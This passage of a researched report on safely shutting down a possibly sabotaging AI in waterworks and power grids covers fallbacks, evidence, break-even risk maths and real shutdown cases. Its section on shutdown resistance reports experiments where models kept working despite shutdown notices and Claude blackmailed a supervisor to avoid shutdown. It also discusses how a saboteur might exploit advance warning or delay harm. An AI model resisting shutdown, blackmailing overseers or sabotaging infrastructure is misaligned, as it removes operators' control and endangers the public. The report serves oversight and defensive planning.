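The developer may also stop the AI without asking the operator. OpenAI runs a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that they are misreading the user's instructions, and it can halt a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A false alarm could halt an agent that runs sixty pumps without anyone at the plant having decided to stop it. The operator's software should treat OpenAI's error message as a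 signal to switch to the fallback.

The monitor's ability to stop an agent depends on how the operator's software connects to the model. OpenAI can automatically halt some kinds of conversation, but for others it only sends an alert, and it doesn't cover requests made through one of its older interfaces. Even an alert that marks a request as paused doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. Staff can check more reliably by watching the pump's own log for new commands.

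### After the AI has stopped

OpenAI also warns that the monitor works with a delay, so an action may finish before it detects a problem, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. Any shutdown likewise leaves in place what the AI has already done. When the staff stop the AI at the waterworks, the pumps may still be set to its schedule for the night, a valve may be halfway through closing, and an order for chemicals may be on its way to the supplier.

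Staff have to go through these commands and decide which to cancel, which to let finish and which to reverse. Deleting all of them at once is quicker but can do harm. Suppose the AI opened a drain valve at two o'clock to flush out sediment and scheduled it to close at three. If the staff delete the schedule at half past two, the valve stays open and the reservoir empties.

Switching off the AI can easily destroy evidence. Cutting a computer's power erases its working memory, which may hold the AI's latest instructions and the programs it was running. If staff unplug the network cable instead, the AI loses its network access to the plant, and a specialist can still copy the memory. OpenAI tells developers to keep the identifiers of the requests and responses involved, the record of the tools the agent used and their own application's records. OpenAI's alerts give at most a category of concern,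 and customers who have arranged for it to keep no data may not get even that. The operator's own logs will often be the main evidence, so the NCSC recommends making them impossible to alter where possible.

The developer may hold some of the evidence, but only for a limited time. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for customer data with its Claude Fable 5 model, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). An operator who asks for records in the sixth week of an investigation may find them deleted, so it is better to ask on the first day.

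The AI may also have made changes that remain after it is switched off. It may have created user accounts, changed the limits in a pump's controller or raised the level at which an alarm sounds. Raising a chlorine alarm from 2 to 4 milligrams per litre causes no trouble until the next overdose. Staff can look for such changes by comparing the current settings with a copy made before the AI was installed. After a year of normal work there may be hundreds of differences, most of them sensible, and someone has to find the reason for each. The comparison won't reveal physical wear, so staff also need to test valves and backup pumps.

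Restarting the AI needs its own decision, though it is often treated as the end of the emergency. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, and it tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. In a plant, by contrast, there is pressure to restart. Each day without the AI adds overtime and tires people, and a tired manager may switch it back on before anyone has explained what happened.

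The waterworks could require three things before a restart: an explanation that fits the evidence, a fix that works on an offline copy of the AI, and a fallback that is still ready. The AI could then return in stages, only giving advice for the first few weeks and later controlling the pump within tight limits. The NCSC suggests running early experiments with agents in office hours, when more people can watch, and that seems just as sensible for an AI restarted after suspected sabotage. If the staff never find the cause, they can't meet all three conditions and have to decide how much risk of sabotage to accept.

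### When there is no time to prepare

Preparing the fallback before switching off the AI works only if staff can finish before the harm occurs. If the fallback takes 20 minutes to start and the handover takes 5, they have time to do both properly when a bad dose will reach the first customers in an hour, but not when it will reach them in ten minutes.

The staff should then start with whatever physically blocks the harm. At the waterworks, someone closes the outlet by hand, and the town uses water from the reservoir for a few hours. During that time, what the AI does to the dose and whether the backup controller works hardly matter. The staff can then go back to the slower order. Storage is therefore one of the most useful safety measures an operator can have, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

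Staff can't pause a power grid, so they may have to switch at once to a half-ready fallback and cut off some customers to make the job manageable. A pilot whose autopilot suddenly pushes the nose down disconnects it and flies by hand, without first checking whether it is a good moment. In both cases the people taking over will be less prepared than they would like.

Preserving evidence is the lowest priority in an emergency, but staff can save some of it with little effort. If unplugging the network cable stops the AI as quickly as cutting the power, unplugging the cable is better because it preserves more evidence. One person can write down the times and photograph the screens while the others work.

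### Do AI models resist shutdown?

All of this assumes that the AI doesn't interfere. According to an old argument, it might, because an AI can't achieve much after it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so staying on may serve one of its goals without serving all of them together.

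The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a formal version of the argument for an agent that can affect the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An AI that wanted the water poisoned and expected a weak fallback to do it would therefore try to get itself shut down, so its cooperation with the shutdown would be a bad sign.

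Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep working as long as nobody objects, and prefer to stop once someone asks. An operator can't tell from Thornley's proof which kind of AI is running the plant, so answering that question partly requires experiments.

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model fetched the problems one at a time by running a command. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

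When the researchers then instructed the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers disagree about what this means. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have given more weight to the first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when they explained that the model should allow the shutdown by running the command for the next problem as usual. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable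 system would replace them and they would be wiped. Self-preservation should have made the models resist more after being told this, so confusion over the instructions looks like the better explanation, at least in this test.

Thorstad adds that the test covered a single task in which no one could come to much harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. But he is arguing against using these results to predict an existential catastrophe, and an operator needs less than that to be concerned. A grid AI that ignores a shutdown because it gives more weight to "keep the lights on" can do the same damage as one trying to survive. Even a 2% failure rate would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

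Anthropic's study of what it called agentic misalignment looked at how an AI might resist shutdown by putting pressure on people. Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran a version of the test on 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

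Critics pointed out that the scenario left the model with few other options and gave it the incriminating emails directly. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It also found that Claude blackmailed the supervisor far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was in a test (7%). This difference makes the result more worrying, although a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal its motives, as Anthropic later found with Mythos 5.

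An AI suspected of sabotaging a waterworks could discourage a shutdown without blackmail by telling the night operator that the hospital would be without water by morning. This might be true. Operators can check such a claim if they know from a drill how long the reservoirs last.

In Palisade's test, the models could interfere because the shutdown script ran on a machine they were using. A switch that the AI can't reach works regardless of the AI's goals or how it reads its instructions. The same principle applies to every step of the sequence, so staff shouldn't rely on a suspected AI to revoke its own credentials or list its pending commands.

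### Should the AI know that a shutdown is coming?

The DeepMind result supports telling the AI before switching it off, because clear instructions and a reason removed the resistance. An honest AI can also help with the handover, for example by mentioning that pump 14 is vibrating or that it has promised the fire brigade extra pressure at noon. If the staff cut it off without warning, they may not find out until the pump fails or the fire brigade lacks pressure.

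But advance notice gives a saboteur time to act. It may have been waiting for a better moment, and announcing the shutdown removes its reason to wait. Clear instructions work on an AI that misunderstood the old ones, but there is much less reason to expect them to work on one that understood and had other goals.

However, it is hard to keep a planned shutdown secret. In Anthropic's test, the model learned of the shutdown from ordinary email. At the waterworks, the AI might see the reservoirs filling up, a second shift on the rota and a test signal from the backup controller. To hide the timing from it, staff have to plan by phone or in person. They can also switch to the backup at irregular intervals throughout the year, so that preparations for a real shutdown look like those for a drill.

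Staff can get most of the benefits of telling the AI about a shutdown without giving it a date. Its standing instructions can state that staff may stop it at any time, how they will do it and that a shutdown overrides every other task. It can write a handover note at the end of every shift, so a recent one always exists. Staff can then wait until the fallback has control and the AI's credentials have been revoked before they tell it anything more. At that point the AI can still answer questions, but it no longer has access to the pumps. Its answers could still mislead, so staff should check anything they act on.

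### Three shutdowns

The three cases below show what happens when an organisation loses a system at very short notice or finds it can't remove one quickly. None involved proven sabotage by an AI, and the first involved no AI.

In May 2021, criminals infected the computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. The company's 5,500 miles of pipe carry petrol and jet fuel from Texas up the East Coast. It stopped the line to contain the threat, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US pipeline regulator proposes nearly $1M fine on Colonial Pipeline*. This was a fail-safe response for the pipeline itself, because fuel can sit in a pipe safely, but not for the people who needed the fuel. Within days, filling stations in several states had run dry. Colonial paid the attackers $4.4 million, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, and began pumping again after about five days.

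A year later, the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, proposed a fine of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the line by hand, and that this had contributed to the national effects of the attack. In particular, it said the company had failed to test its internal communication plan for manual operation. Such a plan matters because, without the central computers, people at pumping stations hundreds of miles apart have to agree by phone or radio when to start each pump.

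In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins objected that the regulator had never set a federal standard for running such a pipeline by hand after a cyberattack, and noted that only cybersecurity guidelines were in force when the attack took place. The objection concerns what the law required in 2021 and does not address how much more fuel a rehearsed plan would have kept moving.

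A government order caused the second shutdown. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* explains that Anthropic had no way to verify users' nationality.

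Anthropic believed the government was concerned that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Nobody had accused the model of acting against its users. Anthropic also disputed the evidence, saying the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the company restored access worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

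Customers lost Anthropic's newest models, but its older ones kept working. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, so most customers had probably been using something else the week before and could go back to it. If the same order had come two years later, they might have had workflows that only the new model could handle. A waterworks that ran on the withdrawn model would have lost its AI on a Friday evening, with no chance to prepare a fallback or a smooth handover. An operator whose AI runs on someone else's computers therefore needs to always have the first two steps of the shutdown ready.

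The third case was far slower. In February 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude on its classified networks and wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, and on 5 March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

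Federal rules define that term as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, but the dispute was over terms of use. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into the model and could leave troops with ineffective equipment. His complaint is at least related to misalignment, but a supplier that openly refuses certain uses is very different from an AI that secretly causes harm.

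Removing Claude was difficult because the military had built it into other systems. Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's platform that helps to identify targets, and the military reportedly used Claude during strikes on Iran. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. By contrast, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

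In June, three months after the formal label, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Six months is workable in a commercial dispute, because the AI keeps working normally in the meantime. If the AI were a real saboteur, six months would be dangerously long, especially since the plan to remove it was widely reported.

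Anthropic stood to lose a deal worth about $200 million a year, when its annual revenue was about $14 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*. The label threatened more than that deal, because military contractors also had to stop using Claude in their defence work. The six months ran out around the beginning of September. Michael said then that the label still applied, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost its court challenge. The fact that the label remains doesn't establish that the military has finished removing Claude.

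## When is stopping less dangerous than carrying on?

A grid company uses an AI to decide, minute by minute, which power stations run and how hard. An alarm has gone off, and the staff put the chance that the AI is a saboteur at 7.4%, which is the probability after one fairly good alarm if 1 in 1,000 systems is a saboteur. The AI is probably honest, but if it isn't, it could black out a city. If the staff stop it, they have to run the grid by a cruder method that causes accidents of its own. A short calculation can compare these risks and show which facts the answer depends on.

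### The break-even probability

The calculation uses expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% daily chance of an accident that kills one person counts as 0.01 expected deaths a day. The staff need six numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the AI is a saboteur
- *a*, the expected deaths per day if an honest AI stays in control (more than zero, because honest systems make mistakes too)
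- *s*, the expected deaths per day if a saboteur stays in control
- *f*, the expected deaths per day under the fallback
- *K*, the one-off expected deaths from switching, for example through a botched handover
- *T*, the number of days until the staff settle the doubt

Over those *T* days, the two choices cost:

carry on = T × [(1 − p) × a + p × s]

stop = K + T × f

At the break-even probability, the two are equal. Dividing both by *T* gives a + p(s − a) = f + K/T, and solving for *p* gives

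p* = (f − a + K/T) ÷ (s − a)

The top of the fraction is the extra daily harm from stopping an honest AI, including the harm of switching spread over the *T* days. The bottom is how much more harm a saboteur does each day than an honest AI. If the bottom is 100 times the top, a suspicion of 1% is enough to justify stopping. Doctors reason similarly when deciding whether to treat a patient before a test confirms the disease.

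Here is the calculation for the grid company, with invented numbers. An honest AI causes 0.01 expected deaths a day, a saboteur causes 1, and the fallback causes 0.05. Switching causes 0.2, and the investigation takes ten days. Then

p* = (0.05 − 0.01 + 0.2/10) ÷ (1 − 0.01) = 0.06 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 6%

The suspicion of 7.4% is just above that threshold, so stopping is slightly better than carrying on. But the staff can also confine the AI. Suppose a saboteur causes 1 expected death a day when unconfined and 0.1 when confined. The table compares the choices over ten days. Its figures are rounded, so the rows may not add up exactly.

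| Choice | Ordinary accidents | Sabotage | Switching | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Stop the AI and use the fallback | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Confine the AI, with no effect on its normal work | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Confine the AI, with three times as many ordinary accidents | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.35 |

Confinement is the best choice by a wide margin, even if staff take so long to approve the AI's commands that ordinary accidents triple. With that many accidents, it still needs to prevent only a little under half of the sabotage to beat stopping.

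Confining the AI raises the break-even probability from 6% to about 67%, so the staff should then stop it only if they become fairly sure that it is a saboteur. A better fallback lowers the break-even probability. If the fallback caused 0.02 expected deaths a day and switching caused 0.05, the break-even probability for an unconfined AI would fall to about 1.5%. Both measures make the public safer, even though they move the break-even probability in opposite directions, so the staff should use it only to decide when to switch.

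The example counts only deaths, for simplicity. A real comparison would also include injuries and lasting damage, and someone would have to decide how many serious injuries count as much as one death.

### How long can the staff wait?

In the table, the staff choose once for all ten days, but they may learn something useful much sooner. Suppose a second, independent alarm of the same quality will give a result tomorrow. If it goes off, the probability of sabotage rises to 86% and the staff stop the AI. If it stays silent, the probability falls to 1.6% and they leave the AI running.

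Leaving the AI in full control for that one day and then acting on the result leads to 0.34 expected deaths over the ten days. Stopping the AI at once and restarting it the next day if the second alarm stays silent leads to 0.50, even if the restart is harmless. Confining the AI for the day would reduce the total to about 0.30.

Waiting is better here because the second alarm has a 93% chance of staying silent, in which case the staff never have to switch to the fallback. That saves 0.19 expected deaths. But each day of waiting adds 0.033, because the suspect AI causes 0.083 expected deaths a day and the fallback only 0.05. The added deaths exceed the saving after five to six days. The staff should therefore wait if the result will arrive in two days, but stop the AI first if it will take eight.

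This assumes that a saboteur wouldn't simply lie low for the day.

The staff may be able to wait longer if they confine the AI. With ordinary accidents tripled, a confined AI causes about 0.035 expected deaths a day, which is fewer than the fallback causes. It still makes sense to set a deadline, even though these figures would let the staff wait indefinitely, because restrictions loosen over time and the estimate of how well they work may be wrong. A deadline also keeps the staff from repeatedly deciding that one more day is safe.

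Nuclear power stations have worked with such deadlines for decades. An American reactor's technical specifications state how long it may keep running with a piece of safety equipment out of order. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of the tanks that hold emergency cooling water. The operator has 72 hours to correct the wrong concentration of boron in the water, but only 24 hours to correct a shortage of water, before the reactor has to shut down.

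These rules assume that shutting down is the safe thing to do. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, examined a case where it may not be. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. If the cooling equipment has failed, shutting the reactor down can be more dangerous than keeping it running while engineers repair the equipment.

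A study of Grand Gulf, a reactor in Mississippi, compared shutting down with continuing to run by estimating the probability of damage to the core. The reactor's standby service water, which cools other safety equipment, has three separate sets of pumps and pipes. With one set broken, continuing to run made core damage about seven times as likely per day as normal. Shutting down was safer only if the repair would take more than about three days, because much of the risk of stopping comes from the shutdown itself, however long the repair takes. With two sets broken, continuing to run made core damage about 160 times as likely as normal. The rules required an immediate shutdown in that case, but shutting down was about twice as risky as running for the average repair time.

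Mankamo and colleagues also warn against trying to repair the equipment, running out of time and then shutting down, because the plant then takes both the risk of carrying on and the risk of stopping. They suggest a deadline in two stages. At the end of the first day, staff judge whether they can repair one set of equipment by the end of the second. If they think they can't, they start the shutdown immediately. Operators could use the same rule for a suspected AI. If the investigators can't say after a day when they will have an answer, the handover should begin while the staff are still fresh.

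The study advises against setting deadlines from such numbers alone. If a plant with two failures gets more time than a plant with one, managers who are late with a single repair have a reason to declare a second failure. A rule that lets operators keep using a suspect AI when they have no fallback would likewise discourage them from building one.

Regulators later took up similar reasoning. In 2006, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for comments on using risk estimates in its rules for rapid shutdowns at one family of reactors (*Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements*). Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has anything comparable for AI sabotage.

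### Where the numbers break down

The least certain number is *s*, the harm a saboteur would do. If it is 10 expected deaths a day instead of 1, the grid company's break-even probability falls from 6% to 0.6%. If it is below 0.07, the break-even probability exceeds 100%, so stopping would do more harm than good even if the AI were certainly a saboteur.

At a suspicion of 7.4%, stopping is better than carrying on unconfined whenever *s* is above about 0.82, so the engineers may only need to agree that a saboteur would do more harm than that, not exactly how much. They can estimate the harm from what the AI is able to do. A saboteur's aims are hard to predict, but the engineers know which power stations the AI controls and how many hospitals would lose power if those stations stopped.

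A rare catastrophe can outweigh all the other risks. Suppose a saboteur has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a long blackout that kills 10,000 people. That adds 1 expected death a day and lowers the break-even probability to 3%. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 0.5%. The staff would have to watch a known saboteur for years to tell these two rates apart.

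The fallback can also lead to catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the handover causes the same blackout adds 1 to the harm of switching and raises the break-even probability to 16%. Counting catastrophe on only one side can produce almost any answer. This is another reason to confine the AI first, because a physical limit on how many power stations it can disconnect at once reduces the damage whichever estimate of the probability is right.

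The formula also assumes that a saboteur does the same harm every day. A saboteur that waits until the investigation is over does no harm during the ten days, so carrying on appears to be the right choice. The harm comes after the staff have cleared the AI, and stopping the AI for those ten days and then restarting it would not prevent it. Only a better investigation, or stricter conditions for returning the AI to full control, would help. But a saboteur that finds out about the investigation may act at once, and *s* would then be much higher than usual.

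The fallback may get worse over time. If staff run the grid by hand and their tiredness adds 0.01 expected deaths a day, the break-even probability rises from 6% to about 11% for a ten-day investigation, and is 19% for a thirty-day one. With a fallback that doesn't get worse, such as a conventional controller, a longer investigation slightly lowers the break-even probability because the harm of switching is spread over more days.

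A grid company that stops its AI can import power from its neighbours when the fallback struggles, but those neighbours will have little to spare if twenty companies use the same model and all stop it on the same day. If this triples the fallback's harm to 0.15 expected deaths a day, the break-even probability rises to 16%. But a saboteur that runs all twenty grids could attack them together, and if that triples *s* as well, the break-even probability falls back to about 5%. The companies would do better to stop the AI a few at a time, beginning with those that have the best fallbacks. The others can then help if something goes wrong, and may learn from the early stops before making their own.

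A single wrong assumption can also undermine an official risk assessment, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's first crash killed 189 people in October 2018. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive to help crews deal with the fault in the flight controls. It then completed an analysis, which found that the fault could cause 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if nobody changed the system, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA still didn't ground the aircraft. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). A second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

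In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing never told the FAA. It also records that a senior FAA official described the first crash as a "one off" in February 2019, a month before the second crash.

The directive was a form of confinement, since it left a suspect system in use and relied on people to limit the damage. Its value depended heavily on the assumption that 99% of crews could cope. If only 90% could, ten times as many would fail. An operator who assumes that staff will catch 90% of a saboteur's harmful commands is making the same kind of guess, and should test it in a drill before relying on it.

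### Deciding by rules set in advance

An operator with an alarm sounding has little time to estimate six numbers, so security teams try to agree on criteria beforehand. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published by the American standards agency in 2012, lists six for choosing how to contain an attack on a computer system. Most of them correspond to a number in the formula:

| NIST's criterion | Its place in the break-even calculation |
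|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | *s*, the harm a saboteur would do |
| Availability of the service | *f*, the harm under the fallback |
| Time and resources needed | *K*, and whether staff can act soon enough |
| Effectiveness, whether partial or full | How far confinement reduces *s* |
| Duration of the measure | How long *f*, or a confined AI's higher *a*, lasts |
| Need to preserve evidence | No direct place, but good evidence shortens *T* |

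NIST replaced this guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The new version still tells teams to consider how long a measure will last, and distinguishes an emergency workaround that they must remove within hours from one that can stay for two weeks. A grid company could label its measures the same way. Human approval of every command might be an emergency workaround, while a cap on how fast the AI changes a power station's output could stay for months.

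Both versions warn against letting an attack continue to watch the attacker, because the attacker may gain more access in the meantime. Operators who leave a suspected AI running to collect evidence face the same danger. If they do wait, they should confine the AI and decide beforehand when to stop waiting.

The older guide adds that containment can trigger damage. In its example, a malicious program regularly contacts another machine. When staff disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails and the program destroys the data on the computer's disk. An AI could similarly schedule a job that opens a circuit breaker at noon unless the AI cancels it each morning. Staff who find such a job before they cut the AI off can delete it. If they may have missed one, they should add that risk to *K*.

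*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. It divides them into accidental cases, in which no AI intends the result, and adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash.

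For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically separate the systems and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges already halt trading in this way, and reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Against an adversary, he recommends increasingly severe steps. People authorise each one and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is over. He treats the two cases differently because a runaway interaction ends when the systems lose contact with one another, whereas an adversary adapts. If people lift the restrictions before they have removed the threat, they face the same danger again.

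Gruetzemacher also matches the response to the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one facility, such as a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by cutting off networks or groups of data centres. Class 2 measures are widespread emergency shutdowns of infrastructure, including electricity, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. He would allow them only to prevent a greater catastrophe, and only with extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. Stopping one grid company's AI would normally be a Class 0 measure, as long as the grid keeps running.

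This fits the break-even calculation, since a more destructive response requires stronger evidence or a worse threat. But Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so it applies only after someone has worked out whether the incident is an accident or an attack, which the grid company doesn't yet know. The company could combine the two approaches by cutting the AI off automatically when it crosses a limit and letting only people reconnect it.

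Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if they fail. On a power grid, that is safe only if the fallback takes over at once. He does favour investment in backup supplies, and he expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable. In the formula, this means lowering *f* and *K*.

*Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recommends that a developer with strong evidence that its model is working against it should stop using the model, disclose the finding and resume only with independent approval. Under the break-even calculation, stopping can be the safer choice much earlier, at a suspicion of 6% in the grid example. Carrying on can still be safer after the evidence is conclusive, if people would die without the service and nothing else can provide it.

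### When there is no substitute

In June 2021, Philips recalled breathing machines because foam inside them could break down, and users might inhale pieces of it or harmful chemicals. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, according to *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* from the FDA, the US medical device regulator. The FDA told people with ventilators at home not to stop using them before talking to their doctor, because for some patients stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

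Someone who can't breathe without a ventilator may die within minutes if it is switched off without a replacement. The break-even probability is then far above 100%, so even certainty that the foam is breaking down wouldn't justify switching the machine off. *Philips Respironics Recalls Certain Ventilators and BiPAP Machines* warned that other ventilators might be scarce or unavailable for such patients.

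Most of the machines had a less critical job. They were CPAP machines, which stop the airway from collapsing during sleep in people with sleep apnoea. Philips at first told these patients to stop using their machines, according to an announcement at the time by Virginia's Medicaid agency, DMAS. Doctors objected that untreated sleep apnoea is dangerous too. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) reports that Philips had received about 1,300 complaints in 2020. Eleven patients had symptoms that needed treatment, such as headaches and sinus infections, but nobody had died or gone to hospital. By November 2021, Philips was also telling CPAP users to consult their doctor.

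The Veterans Health Administration, which treats American military veterans, had patients with 725,145 recalled devices and expected replacements to take more than a year. It invited patients to see a sleep specialist instead of deciding from their records whether they should continue treatment. The records didn't show whether a patient had used an ozone cleaner, which damages the foam, whether they had seen black particles in the tube, or how much the treatment helped them. At the Cleveland Clinic, another provider, patients advised by doctors to continue had worse sleep apnoea and more heart and lung disease.

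In effect, the doctors estimated a separate break-even probability for each patient. Operators of a suspected AI could do the same for each site. A hospital with enough nurses to watch every patient might stop the AI at a low level of suspicion, while one with half its nursing posts empty might have to confine the AI and keep using it until help arrives. If there aren't enough spare staff and equipment for every site, someone has to decide which sites get them first. Philips planned to replace machines in the order in which patients registered. The Veterans Health Administration considered that approach and a lottery, but chose to start with the patients in greatest clinical need.

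Attempts to make the suspect machines safer had drawbacks too. Philips recommended fitting a filter to ventilators that patients had to keep using. The FDA said that Philips hadn't shown that the filters reduced the risk, and that the filters couldn't stop the chemicals. *What Circuits, Masks and Filters Should Be Used* describes a laboratory test in which ventilators with added filters delivered less air at lower pressure, and breaths took more effort to trigger. According to *Impact of additional HEPA filter on APAP performance and CPAP pressure level*, the FDA first mentioned filters as a possibility for CPAP machines, then advised against them in November 2021. The filters are a real example of confinement that raises *a*, the ordinary harm, without being certain to protect patients.

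The recall supports continued use only up to a point. Patients could reasonably accept a small daily risk for a year because foam breaks down gradually, so the risk was unlikely to jump overnight. The risk from a saboteur could jump overnight, because it could react to an investigation or wait until no doctor is on duty. An operator with no substitute for its AI therefore needs tighter limits and constant checks while it builds one.

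Replacement can also bring new faults. In December 2022, the FDA warned about some ventilators that Philips had repaired and returned to patients. The new foam could come loose and block airflow, and some machines still had pieces of the old foam inside.

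## Who can order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

Even if stopping the AI at the waterworks is the safer choice, someone needs the authority to order the shutdown and the means to carry it out. Four parties could act, but each has only part of the information needed to decide.

| Who | What they know | What they can reach | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room staff | The state of the plant at this minute, but little about the model | Valves, pumps and the switch to the fallback | Their jobs, if they stop an honest AI and something goes wrong |
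| The operator's management | The fallback, the rota and the contracts | Money, extra staff and the AI's accounts | Income, the company's licence and lawsuits |
| The developer | How the model behaves in tests and for other customers, but not what its output controls | Every copy on its own computers | Sales, reputation and claims from customers it cuts off |
| A regulator | Reports from many companies, often days old | Legal orders, which others have to carry out | Public trust, whether it acts too early or too late |

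The night operator can act fastest but has the least protection. She has to explain the overtime and the brown water if she stops an AI that wasn't sabotaging the plant, but if she leaves one running that was, she can point out that nobody told her to stop it. Managers who want her to act need to promise in writing beforehand that they won't punish her for a reasonable false alarm.

They can also decide who may order a step based on how easily it can be reversed. The night operator could switch the pump to the backup controller without asking anyone, because she can switch it back in the morning. Running without the AI for a month affects staffing and maintenance, so that decision belongs to management. Someone who is neither paying for nor working the overtime during the shutdown should be involved in the decision to restart the AI.

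### When the developer acts from a distance

Suppose the developer discovers that copies of its model are sabotaging customers abroad. It has good reason to stop every copy immediately. It can see the text and numbers that customers send, but it may not know what they are for. A request to raise a setting from 1.0 to 1.1 could concern chlorine in drinking water or syrup in a soft-drink factory.

The developer may not know that the waterworks is a customer. Many operators buy control software from a supplier, and the supplier holds the account with the developer. A warning would then go to the supplier, whose office may be closed for the weekend. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that most companies cannot see clearly which models, subcontractors and outside services are behind a single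 application. Developers can have similar trouble seeing who uses their models.

The waterworks can reduce this danger by telling the developer, through the supplier if necessary, what the AI controls, how long the fallback takes to start and a phone number that someone answers at night. If the fallback needs 25 minutes, the developer could cut off the soft-drink factory at once and give the waterworks half an hour. The warning should go by phone, so that the AI doesn't see it first. But every customer has a reason to call itself essential. Half an hour may also be enough for a saboteur to do its damage, so the staff need to confine the AI as soon as the call comes.

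Running the model on the waterworks' own computers avoids the remote shutdown. But the developer then can't stop the model in an emergency, and the waterworks has to act on the warning itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

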